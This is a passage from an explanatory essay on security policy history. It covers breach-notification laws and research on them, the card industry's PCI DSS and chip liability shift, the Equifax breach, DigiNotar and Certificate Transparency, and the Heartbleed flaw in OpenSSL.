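Here *law* is 1 if the state has a law in force and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona and North Dakota, and the period effect accounts for nationwide changes. The other factors include unemployment and general fraud complaints. If complaints rose by 4 percent in states that had just adopted a law and by 10 percent elsewhere, *b* would be roughly minus 6 percent.

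Romanosky and colleagues found a reduction close to that, 6.1 percent in the published paper. An earlier version estimated 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. A 5.7 percent reduction works out to a saving of about $87 million a year.

The researchers checked whether states with the worst identity theft had legislated first, which could have skewed the result, and found no sign of it. But the size of the effect is a little hard to believe. They describe it as a fall in thefts caused by breaches, though the complaints they counted covered identity theft of every kind, including theft from stolen wallets and post. By their figures, breaches caused at most about 35 percent of cases with a known cause. To lower the total by 6 percent, the laws would have had to prevent about one in six of the thefts that breaches caused.

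Letters alone seem unlikely to have done that. Fewer than 10 percent of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring, and 44 percent of identity theft victims in another survey had ignored notification letters.

To test whether California's disclosure law led companies to improve their security, Murciano-Goroff measured the age of their server software. When a browser requests a page, the server usually reports which version of its software it is running, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved those reports for years. To isolate the law's effect, he compared businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, inside and outside California, since those outside had few Californian customers to notify.

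After the law, Californian firms that used Apache, the most popular web server program, ran versions about ten days newer than they otherwise would have. Their software was on average more than 19 months old, and the improvement was between 1.7 and 2.7 percent, depending on how servers with hidden version numbers were treated. Firms with more than 250 employees responded more strongly, and users of Microsoft's server showed no clear change. Updating a web server is only one part of security, and a company might have spent its money on encryption instead. Still, ten days is very little for a law that supporters hoped would shame companies into better security.

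The shame of disclosing a breach pushes companies to improve security only if customers leave. Telang, one of Romanosky's co-authors, later studied this with Hydari and Liang. Their paper, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), found no fall in revenue at an American retailer after it disclosed a breach.

Studies disagree on whether notification laws reduce breaches. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and considered the result precise enough to rule out more than a small effect. Other researchers, using much the same method, found a significant decrease.

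Some of the disagreement may come from treating fifty different state laws as one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examined their provisions separately, comparing each state with a weighted average of other states whose identity theft rates had previously followed a similar pattern. Requiring companies to notify customers lowered identity theft complaints by 3 to 5 percent. Requiring them to notify a state regulator as well lowered complaints by about 10 percent. Laws that required companies to send letters even about low-risk breaches appeared to raise complaints by 5 percent, perhaps because people stop reading warnings that come too often.

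Romanosky and colleagues found no benefit from stricter laws, but their definition of strictness did not include whether companies had to report breaches to a regulator. Unlike most people who receive a breach letter, a regulator can investigate and impose penalties. This difference also matters for proposals to make AI companies report incidents.

### What the card networks could compel

Card networks can change how shops handle card numbers by putting requirements in their contracts, whereas a state has to pass a law and enforce it. Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB had each developed their own security rules, and in December 2004 they issued the first version of a common set, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its twelve requirements cover matters such as encryption, software patches and plans for responding to an intrusion. The most important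 one forbids businesses to keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a purchase, since a thief needs that data to copy the card.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing, describes how enforcement worked. Small businesses certified their own compliance, and large ones had to pass an outside assessment every year. The card networks could fine a business that failed or stop it from taking cards, which few shops could survive. Compliance could cost the largest merchants as much as $18 million a year, yet Visa told the committee that about 90 percent of US merchants had demonstrated it.

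The breach at TJX, a discount clothing retailer, showed that the card networks did not always use their power. Intruders took more than 47 million customer records, and the company disclosed the theft in early 2007. TJX had not been certified as compliant. According to court filings in a lawsuit by banks, it had not met nine of the card industry's twelve security requirements, and Visa knew of shortcomings and had agreed to suspend fines while TJX worked on them. The breach cost TJX $178 million, Romanosky and colleagues report, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 percent.

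Two breaches in 2008 involved certified firms. Hannaford, a supermarket chain, received its certificate on 28 February, a day after learning that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. The thieves had installed a program on servers at every store to copy card data as customers paid, so a rule against storing the data could not prevent the theft.

Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest payment processor in the country, was a bigger target because it handled transactions for many thousands of shops. Prosecutors later said thieves had taken more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies. In a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), Heartland said that assessors had certified it five years in a row, most recently in April 2008, and that the intrusion into its payment system began in May.

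The industry did not accept that these cases discredited the standard. Robert Russo, who ran the council that maintains PCI DSS, told the committee that the council had never found a breached company to be fully compliant at the time of the breach. Visa's witness said much the same.

This defence is weaker than it sounds, because investigators can nearly always find some requirement that the company had let slip before a break-in, so almost no breach could count against the standard. Russo had a better argument when he compared an assessment to a single frame of a film, because one missed patch can put a company out of compliance the next day. But banks and customers rely on the certificate for the rest of the year. The company under assessment also hired and paid the assessor, an arrangement that Anderson had criticised in the Common Criteria. Auditors later made a similar mistake at DigiNotar,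 a Dutch certificate authority.

Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, though Electronic Payments International reported that Heartland could keep processing payments under strict conditions. Heartland also agreed to pay banks that had issued Visa cards up to $60 million, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*. Expelling Heartland would have cut off shops that had done nothing wrong, and Visa would have lost their business. A gatekeeper's threat of exclusion is much less credible against one of its largest partners than against a small shop.

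PCI DSS has lasted more than twenty years. The card networks still impose it, and businesses had to meet the last requirements of its fourth version by the end of March 2025. Its effect on theft is harder to measure, because no comparable group of merchants went without it. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the 2009 hearing, thought the standard had some value but that much of the problem lay in the card itself. Anyone who obtained the data on a magnetic stripe could make a working copy of the card, whatever the rules for storing that data.

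### Chip cards and a $500 purchase

A magnetic stripe gives the terminal the same data for every purchase. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card, and uses it to calculate a new code for each purchase, which the issuing bank can check. A thief who records one purchase cannot reuse its code.

Chip cards had already reduced fraud within Britain. According to figures Clarke cited, losses on card transactions there fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, after banks and shops moved to chips. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46 percent between 2006 and 2007, because criminals took copies of the customers' cards to countries where terminals still read the magnetic stripe.

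The United States was the most important of those countries. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), a speaker said that it had 30 percent of the world's card transactions and 47 percent of the fraud losses. By those figures, an American transaction lost about twice as much to fraud, on average, as one elsewhere. Adoption was delayed because chips and the terminals that read them are useless without each other, so neither banks nor shops wanted to pay first. The retail chain Target had issued its own chip cards in the early 2000s but abandoned them when other companies did not follow.

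To break the deadlock, Visa announced in August 2011 that from 1 October 2015 the cost of counterfeit fraud in shops would fall on whichever side had failed to adopt chips. The other networks introduced similar rules.

Suppose a thief copies a stolen card number onto a blank card and uses it to buy a $500 television. The real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back. Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card normally bore the loss and the shop kept its $500, regardless of what equipment either of them used. After that date, who bore the loss depended on the equipment each of them used.

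| Who loses the $500 after October 2015 | Shop's terminal reads only stripes | Shop's terminal reads chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bank issued a card without a chip | Bank | Bank |
| Bank issued a card with a chip | Shop | Bank |

The rule changed only one of the four outcomes, but that changed the incentives for both banks and shops. A bank that issued chip cards could now pass the loss to any shop with an old terminal. Once most banks had issued chip cards, a shop with an old terminal risked losing both the television and the payment for it, and a new terminal costing a few hundred dollars could pay for itself by stopping a single fraud. In the British cash-machine disputes that Anderson described, banks grew careless because customers bore the loss. Under the liability shift, the loss fell on the party that could have prevented the fraud, not on customers. Enforcement required no inspections,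 because each disputed purchase showed whether the shop had used a chip terminal.

### Whether the Target breach caused the change

Between 27 November and 15 December 2013, intruders stole about 40 million card numbers from the tills at Target. They also stole contact details of up to 70 million people. Target, too, had passed a PCI DSS assessment, in September of that year. The breach led Congress to hold hearings and the company's chief executive to leave, and popular accounts often credit it with bringing chip cards to America.

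The simplest version of that story is wrong, because Visa had set the deadline more than two years earlier and did not bring it forward afterwards. Congress did not require chips either. The speaker who gave the fraud figures at the 2014 hearing opposed writing detailed technical standards into law, arguing that government moves too slowly.

The Target breach sped up the move to chip cards. Target told Congress that it would spend $100 million on chip technology and have it in stores by early 2015, more than six months ahead of its previous plan. In October 2014, President Obama ordered federal agencies to move their own payment cards and terminals to chips.

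Most shops moved more slowly. In September 2015, nearly two years after the Target breach and just before the deadline, Visa counted only about 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards. By March 2019 it counted 3.7 million. Visa gave petrol pumps a later deadline because they cost more to replace, and eventually postponed it to April 2021. Many pumps still read only the stripe in 2020. Petrol stations had seen the same news about Target, so if alarm over the breach had been the main reason for switching, they should have switched at about the same time as other shops, but their adoption followed their own deadline.

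Retailers had complained about the cost of new terminals, and without a breach as public as Target's, the card networks might have postponed the main deadline, as they did the one for fuel pumps. This effect is hard to measure. At most, one can reasonably say that the breach hastened a change already under way and perhaps kept it on schedule.

The move to chip cards reduced counterfeit fraud, the kind it was meant to prevent. By Visa's figures, counterfeit losses in March 2019 were 62 percent lower than in September 2015 across all US merchants, and 87 percent lower at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals. The second figure somewhat overstates the effect of chips, since thieves with copied cards would have moved to shops with old terminals.

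Thieves also moved online, where a buyer types in the card number and the chip plays no part. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on in-person purchases fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote purchases rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total losses therefore rose, although card spending was growing too. Online merchants already bore most of the cost of this fraud, so they had a strong incentive to prevent it. That incentive was not enough by itself, because they had no safeguard as good as the chip.

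### Equifax and the missing federal law

A bank can replace a stolen card number in a few days, but it can't replace a stolen date of birth or Social Security number, the identifier that American lenders use to look up a borrower. In 2017, intruders stole such details from Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing records and sell them to lenders. The intruders used a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building websites. A patch had been available for about two months, but Equifax had not installed it on the system they attacked. The breach affected 147 million people, nearly half the US population.

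Few of the people affected had chosen to deal with Equifax, and they could not take their business elsewhere, because its customers are lenders. Disclosure could therefore hardly lead consumers to punish the company for carelessness, and regulators had to do it instead. In 2019 Equifax agreed with the FTC, another federal agency and the states to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, and to have outsiders assess its security every two years. ChoicePoint had accepted a similar audit thirteen years earlier. Equifax's settlement was far larger than ChoicePoint's, but it still came to only four or five dollars for each person affected.

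The breach also led Congress to make credit freezes free nationwide, under a law passed in May 2018 that took effect that September. A freeze stops a credit bureau from showing someone's record to new lenders, who will then usually refuse to open an account for a thief with a stolen Social Security number. Like the chip, the freeze already existed when the crisis came. California had allowed freezes under a 2002 law, and in 2005 the privacy advocate Chris Hoofnagle told Pew that a freeze was "much more important than notice", but many states let bureaus charge people who had not yet become victims. People must still ask each bureau separately for a freeze and lift it before applying for a loan.

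Congress did not pass a general breach-notification law. Murciano-Goroff noted that none existed in 2019, and when Kesari's article appeared in 2024, federal disclosure duties still covered only particular groups, such as holders of health data, publicly traded companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The success of the state laws may be part of the reason. Once every state had one, a federal law offered consumers little that was new, and companies that wanted a single national rule had to persuade states to give up their own. Kesari warned that a federal law that merely copied the states' basic requirements would probably have no additional effect and might prevent states from trying the stronger provisions that had worked best.

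## The DigiNotar break-in and Certificate Transparency

Visa stopped short of cutting Heartland off from card payments. Browser makers can similarly cut off certificate authorities, the organisations that sign digital certificates confirming that an encryption key belongs to a given website. In 2011 an intruder used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers cut DigiNotar off, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Over the next fourteen years they built and enforced Certificate Transparency, which makes false certificates much harder to hide.

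### How a browser decides whom to trust

When someone visits a website whose address begins with "https", the site's server sends the browser a certificate. This file contains the site's name, its encryption key, an expiry date and the signature of the authority that issued the certificate. The browser has a built-in list, called a trust store, of authorities whose signatures it accepts. An authority on the list can authorize others to issue certificates, so the browser may have to follow a chain of signatures to reach a name on the list. If it reaches one, it opens an encrypted connection. Otherwise it shows a full-screen warning.

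An authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, whether or not the site's owner is its customer. Nothing technical prevents this, as Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues explain in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*. Google might buy all its certificates from one company, but browsers would accept a certificate for google.com from any of the others, and the user would see the same padlock. Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*, an article from 2014, put the number of organisations with this power at several hundred. (He was one of the Google engineers who developed the system.)

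Anderson had argued that buyers will not pay for security they cannot see. In this market, even a buyer who could recognise a careful authority gained little by choosing it, because a forger would target the most careless authority on the list.

To use a false certificate, an attacker must get between the victim and the real site, for instance by running a wireless hotspot or controlling an Internet provider. Governments are well placed to do this.

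### Two break-ins in 2011

On 15 March 2011, an intruder took over the account of a partner firm that handled certificate requests for Comodo, one of the largest certificate authorities, and obtained nine false certificates within two hours. They covered login pages at Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft, two Google addresses and the site that distributes Firefox add-ons, according to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011). An internal check at Comodo found the certificates almost immediately, and Comodo told the browser makers, who blocked them. Eleven days later, Comodo stopped another intruder, probably the same one, in a reseller's account, according to its *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011). The digital-rights group EFF thought the incident had come close to an Internet-wide security meltdown.

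Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. It was small by world standards, but it supplied certificates for many Dutch government services. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT later reconstructed the break-in. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

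DigiNotar kept those servers in a physically secure room, but attackers could reach them over its internal network. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, found that one user name and password gave access to all of them, and that the password was weak. The public web servers lacked patches, and none of the servers Fox-IT examined had antivirus software. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, in the names of Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and many others. Nobody knows the full number, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on the same servers.

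On 19 July, a routine test that had been broken started working again and revealed certificates that did not match the office records. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find and hired a security firm. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem. They did not tell the browser makers, and they had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com.

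From 4 August, attackers used that certificate on a large scale in Iran. They most likely planted false entries in the directories that computers use to look up a site's numerical address, so that requests for Gmail went to the attackers' machine. The machine presented the false certificate, and most browsers accepted it. Browsers could check with a DigiNotar server whether the certificate was still valid, but the server returned "good" for any serial number not on its list of revoked certificates. DigiNotar had no record of this certificate, so it was not on the list.

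Other browsers accepted the fraudulent certificate, but Google's Chrome showed a warning because it had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted the warning on a help forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after it had discovered the break-in.

Victims' browsers sent the validity requests from 298,140 Internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. Most of the other addresses that Fox-IT sampled belonged to services that hide a user's location, so nearly all the victims were probably in Iran. The number of people is uncertain because one address can serve many people and some old browsers sent no requests. Whoever intercepted the traffic could have read e-mail and captured passwords.

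The mass interception began sixteen days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, so an earlier warning might have prevented most of it. But a warning would have helped only if browser makers had stopped accepting all of DigiNotar's certificates, because blocking just the known forgeries would have left the Google certificate working.

### Why Mozilla expelled DigiNotar and kept Comodo

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, removed DigiNotar from its trust store within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gave three reasons. DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks, some of them for Mozilla's own add-ons site, and had said nothing. Nobody could tell how many more there were. Attackers were also already using the false certificates. The statement said that "the integrity of the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy" and contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, which had caught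 its false certificates, contained the damage and reported it at once.

One reader complained in the comments that Mozilla had made itself "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. Other readers wanted Comodo expelled as well. One commenter objected that this would teach authorities to hide their mistakes, which seems right. If browser makers had punished both companies equally, the next authority to discover a break-in would have had no reason to report it.

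Size may also have protected Comodo. Asghari and colleagues cite an EFF estimate that one of Comodo's signing certificates had directly signed about 85,000 website certificates. Authorities that depended on it covered another 120,000 domains. They note that several larger authorities had also been breached and suffered milder consequences than DigiNotar. Intruders broke into Verisign in 2010, for example, but this became widely known only in 2012, through a filing to investors. Comodo was both more honest than DigiNotar and much harder to do without, so these two cases cannot show which mattered more to the browser makers.

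Removing even a small certificate authority was disruptive. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, at the government's request, but withdrew the exemption after the government concluded from its own review that it could no longer vouch for them. Laurie writes that losing these certificates stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and purchasing electricity on the international market. Arnbak (2012), in *Certificate Authority Collapse*, reports that Microsoft delayed its automatic update throughout September, and that the Dutch government allowed some DigiNotar certificates until August 2012.

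The Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, cancelled DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding electronic signatures on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Prosecutors also looked into possible criminal negligence over the late disclosure, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

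DigiNotar had passed regular audits by well-known accounting firms. Yet *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reports that OPTA found it had fallen short of the audit standard on quite a few points. The card industry defends its own audits by saying that a company can pass one day and slip the next. That defence is hard to accept here, because one weak password opened every certificate server, and DigiNotar is unlikely to have set up its network that way between one audit and the next. Anyone who proposes audits of AI companies has to account for the possibility that auditors will pass a company despite serious flaws.

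### How a public log works

The break-in showed that a browser maker could punish a certificate authority only after finding out which certificates it had signed. Certificate Transparency makes authorities publish their certificates so that site owners can look for any issued for their sites that they did not request.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs. Anyone can run a log, but each browser maker decides which logs it will accept.
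2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The authority puts the promises into the finished certificate and delivers it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser checks the promises as well as the authority's signature. If they are missing or invalid, it refuses the connection.
5. The logs add the certificate to their public records.
6. Monitors, which may be site owners, researchers or companies offering the service, read the logs and look for certificates that should not exist.

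The log operator's job is to make sure nobody can use a certificate without exposing it to people who can judge whether it is genuine, which the operator does not do itself.

Laurie explains that the designers first wanted each certificate to contain proof that it was already in the log. But a reliable log keeps copies in several places, and those copies must agree on the order of entries before anyone can produce a proof. Reaching agreement could take hours or days during a network failure. Certificate authorities refused to make customers wait, so the designers settled for a signed promise to add the certificate, which a log can issue almost immediately.

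An operator could still break its promise, or delete an embarrassing entry later. The logs guard against this with a Merkle tree, which depends on a hash function. A hash function turns any file into a short string, here 32 bytes long. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

Suppose a log holds four certificates, whose hashes are *h1*, *h2*, *h3* and *h4*. The operator joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then hashes the two results together:

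left = H(*h1*, *h2*)

right = H(*h3*, *h4*)

root = H(left, right)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Altering any certificate would change its hash, then the hash above it, and finally the root.

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of only two hashes, *h4* and *left*. The person checking already has the certificate and can calculate *h3*. Combining *h3* with *h4* gives *right*, and combining *left* with *right* gives the *root*. If this matches the signed root, the certificate must be in the tree.

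Each level added to the tree doubles the number of certificates it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* certificates needs a proof of about log₂ *n* hashes. A log of a million certificates needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs 30, or 960 bytes. Without the tree, anyone checking the log would have to download all of it.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added certificates and has not changed or removed any. Suppose the four-certificate log grows to eight. The new root is then H(old root, *new*), where *new* is the combined hash of the four additions. The operator supplies *new*, and anyone who kept the old root can combine the two and compare the result with the new root. If the operator had altered an old certificate, the results would not match. (When the numbers are not powers of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but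 it stays short.)

Neither proof prevents a log operator from keeping two trees, one with the false certificate to show to victims and one without it to show to the site's owner. Laurie proposed that browsers and servers pass signed roots to one another, which he called gossip. Two signed roots that could not belong to the same log would prove the fraud. In 2014 the details were still undecided. Four years later, *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues) described such checks as still experimental. Meanwhile Chrome relied on a simpler safeguard, requiring promises from at least two logs, one run by Google and one by somebody else, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both.

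### Why the rival proposals failed

Chrome had exposed the DigiNotar fraud by a different method, key pinning, in which a browser has a list in advance of which keys or authorities to accept for a site. Extending pinning to all sites seemed natural. Each site would send its own pins, and a browser that had visited the site once would reject any certificate that didn't match them until the pins expired.

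Pinning can lock visitors out of a site if its owner makes a mistake. Suppose a shop pins its key for 60 days and loses the key the next day. Returning customers cannot reach the shop for almost two months, and the shop cannot announce a new pin, because an attacker could then do the same. A pin that lasts one day avoids the long lockout but protects only people who visited within the past day. Google could fix its own pins by updating Chrome, but an ordinary shop had no such option.

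Few site owners took the risk of key pinning. For *Mission Accomplished?*, Amann, Gasser and colleagues scanned 193 million domain names in April 2017. They found that Certificate Transparency already covered about 7 million domains, while key pinning was rare and often set up incorrectly. Google later decided to drop support for pins announced by websites.

Other schemes each failed at least one of the conditions Laurie set for Chrome. "Notary" services scanned the web so that a browser could check whether a certificate had been seen before. But a new certificate looks suspicious even when the site has just renewed its old one, and the extra check delays the page. Another proposal let site owners publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for them. Authorities have had to check these lists since September 2017, which catches mistakes by honest authorities. The lists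 would not have stopped DigiNotar's intruder, who had no reason to check them.

Later measurements support Laurie's criticism of pinning, although he was promoting his own system and had reason to find fault with the alternatives. Certificate Transparency put most of the work on a few authorities and browser makers, while pinning depended on millions of site owners being careful, many of whom had never heard of DigiNotar.

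### From the first log to a general rule

Part of the remedy predated the DigiNotar break-in. By April 2011 Google was keeping a catalogue of certificates that its web crawler had found. It opened its first certificate log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates from the crawler, according to the Certificate Transparency project's own history, *Our Story*. But publishing certificates was still voluntary, and few certificate authorities had much reason to do it.

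Google began with a mild penalty. Some site owners paid extra for "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checked the organisation behind the site. Chrome showed that organisation's name beside the address, but from early 2015 it stopped doing so if the certificate lacked promises from log operators to record it. Google had announced this in September 2013, but most authorities complied only in the last month before the deadline. They complied even though research suggested that users might not notice a missing name, perhaps because the display was a large part of what their customers were paying for.

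Chrome then required Symantec, a large authority that had issued certificates improperly, to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. From late July 2018, Chrome refused certificates from any authority if they were issued after 30 April that year and lacked valid promises from logs to record them. Apple imposed a similar rule for certificates issued after 15 October 2018.

Firefox began requiring logging much later, in 2025, first with version 135 on desktop and then with version 145 on Android, according to Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency*. An earlier trial version had run into performance problems, and Firefox's developers doubted that the benefit justified the work.

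Chrome's general rule came seven years after the break-in, and Firefox's came seven years after that. By Downs's account, public alarm would have faded long before then. That hardly mattered here, because Google could change what Chrome accepted without a law or its customers' approval. Logging is still compulsory fifteen years after the crisis, and the main browsers reject certificates from an authority that ignores the requirement. Of the responses described so far, this one most clearly meets the test for lasting change.

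Refusing certificates could have broken a good part of the web. Stark and colleagues used statistics from Chrome to measure how much broke. In the week ending 2 September 2018, soon after the general rule took effect, 42.6 percent of encrypted connections were subject to it, and 99.5 percent of those complied, which implies that Chrome blocked only about one encrypted connection in 500. Missing promises accounted for 3.4 percent of the certificate errors that stopped a page from loading. When browsers had earlier stopped accepting certificates that used an outdated hash function, those certificates caused 9.4 percent of Chrome's certificate errors over two months.

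Eight of the ten websites that caused the most errors that week belonged to governments. Users clicked past 49 percent of these warnings, compared with 28 percent of all the certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. Some switched browsers instead. One wrote on a help forum, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like". The browser maker that moves first therefore risks losing users, who lose the protection when they leave and may not come back.

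Most of the researchers worked for Google, which had designed the system and had an interest in its success. But they also published the embarrassing figures, and a large failure in the web's most popular browser would have been hard to hide. They give three reasons for the smooth rollout.

The most important is probably that website owners did not have to do anything. One authority could protect all its customers by changing its software. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, could do the same, and it logged its certificates voluntarily. It accounted for about 42 percent of the complying sites among the 10,000 most popular.

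Introducing the rule in stages also exposed mistakes before several authorities could make them at once, which would have done much more damage. Symantec had let customers hide part of a site's name from the logs. The option was meant for private networks, but several popular public sites had chosen it by accident, and Chrome rejected their certificates when it began enforcing logging for Symantec. Logging failures fell from 1.2 percent of certificate errors in early September 2016 to 0.3 percent by mid-October.

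Finally, Google could adjust the penalty when a log failed. In February 2017, a log run by the company Venafi published two conflicting versions of its record after a cloud outage forced it to revert to an old copy. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the conflict. Google stopped accepting the log's new promises but let most existing certificates keep working, because they also carried promises from other logs. The decision affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

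Stark and colleagues doubt that Certificate Transparency would have succeeded without the support of Google and Cloudflare. Google owned a popular browser, ran many of the logs, and was the most prominent victim of the Iranian attack. Few companies have had both as strong a motive and as much power to fix a shared weakness.

### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

A log exposes a false certificate but does not stop an authority from issuing it. If Chrome had required logging in 2011, the false Google certificate of 10 July would have had to appear in a public log soon after the intruder made it. Google would have had more than three weeks to find it before the mass interception began. If the attackers had used the certificate within an hour, the log would have helped only after the attack.

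Someone also has to check the logs. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a service that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for it without permission (Cloudflare, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). Fina said that it had made them for internal tests and entered the wrong address. It revoked five of them within 33 minutes, but three were still valid on 3 September 2025, when Zhang raised the matter on a public mailing list (*Incident Report*, 2025).

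Cloudflare knew the system well, since it runs logs and sells a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It wrote, "We failed three times". Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. It had no adequate filter for the huge number of legitimate certificates issued in its name. Because those certificates set off so many false alarms, it had not switched on alerts for every domain it owned. Staff had also misjudged two reports from outsiders in the days before Zhang's message.

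Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most software outside browsers, including most programs that connect to services like 1.1.1.1, does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept these out of the logs and they would still have worked in any such program that trusted Fina.

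Logging also reduces privacy for honest users, because every logged certificate publishes the name of the site it covers, which may be an internal address that a company would prefer to keep secret. Several organisations have asked for a way to hide such names, but a log that allowed this would also let a dishonest authority conceal certificates it should not have issued.

### Expulsion without a crisis

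Symantec's removal suggests that browser makers will expel even large certificate authorities, which was reasonable to doubt in 2011. In January 2018, about 27 percent of the complying sites among the 10,000 most popular, or roughly a thousand sites, used Symantec's certificates. The logs had shown that Symantec had improperly issued thousands of certificates, and all the major platforms eventually stopped trusting it. They also rejected WoSign, a Chinese authority that had put false dates on certificates, and, in 2019, the French authority Certinomis. These examples come from the Certificate Transparency project's own history, which stresses its successes, but in each case anyone could inspect the evidence in the logs.

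Browser makers also found a gentler way to expel an authority. In a comment on the 2011 article about DigiNotar, Mozilla developer Bob Relyea wrote that Firefox would probably gain the ability to reject certificates by date. That was of limited use while an authority could backdate a certificate, as WoSign did. A log's promise to include a certificate carries its own date, which the authority cannot alter.

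Chrome and Mozilla refused certificates issued after November 2024 by Entrust, another established authority. Cloudflare reports that they cited concerns about Entrust's compliance with security standards, not a break-in or an attack on users. Certificates Entrust had already sold could keep working until they expired, and the company arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com. Customers therefore had time to switch, unlike Dutch drivers and customs agents in 2011.

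## Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the funding of open-source software

Browser makers can cut off a certificate authority that breaks their rules, but nobody can cut off a company that uses open-source software without helping to maintain it. Two serious flaws in such software, Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021, prompted large technology companies to pledge millions of dollars to the people who maintain it. The money pledged after Heartbleed rescued one important project but did not lead to steady funding for the rest, and fundraisers had to start again after Log4Shell.

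### Free code and its maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy, change and use without paying. Most programmers start from ready-made components, called packages, that each do one job, such as compressing files or encrypting a connection. The average program contains 180 packages, according to figures from the software firm Sonatype that Cybersecurity Dive quoted in 2025.

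A maintainer decides which changes go into a component and publishes new versions. Many maintainers are volunteers who started out solving a problem of their own. Anyone can copy their code for free without asking permission, so a component can end up in millions of products while the same one or two people maintain it in their spare time.

By 2014 OpenSSL was among the most important of these components. It encrypted connections for the most popular web server programs and was the default encryption library on Android phones. Two developers did most of the work on it.

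### What Heartbleed exposed

Two computers can check that their encrypted connection is still working by exchanging a short message called a heartbeat. One sends some text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. If an attacker sent the single letter "a" but stated that it was 60,000 characters long, the server would return the "a" and the next 59,999 characters in its memory. Those might include passwords or the secret key behind the site's certificate, and the key would let the attacker impersonate the site.

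The flaw had been in OpenSSL's releases since March 2012. A Google employee found it on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. OpenSSL published a patch on 7 April.

Nobody had counted the vulnerable sites beforehand, but *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that they made up between about 24 and 55 percent of encrypted sites among the million most popular. The upper limit is based on the 60 percent of these encrypted sites that still supported heartbeats two days after the patch, 91 percent of which ran on server programs known to be affected. For the lower limit, the researchers looked for sites offering newer forms of encryption that OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat. About 33 percent did, and 73 percent of those used affected server programs.

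After two days, only 11.5 percent of sites were still vulnerable, so roughly half to four-fifths of the affected sites had patched. The 500 most popular sites had all done so. Patching then slowed, and 3.1 percent of sites were still vulnerable on 4 June. Far fewer owners replaced keys that attackers might already have copied. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10 percent replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those kept the same key, so the new certificate gave no added protection.

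### A budget of $2,000 a year

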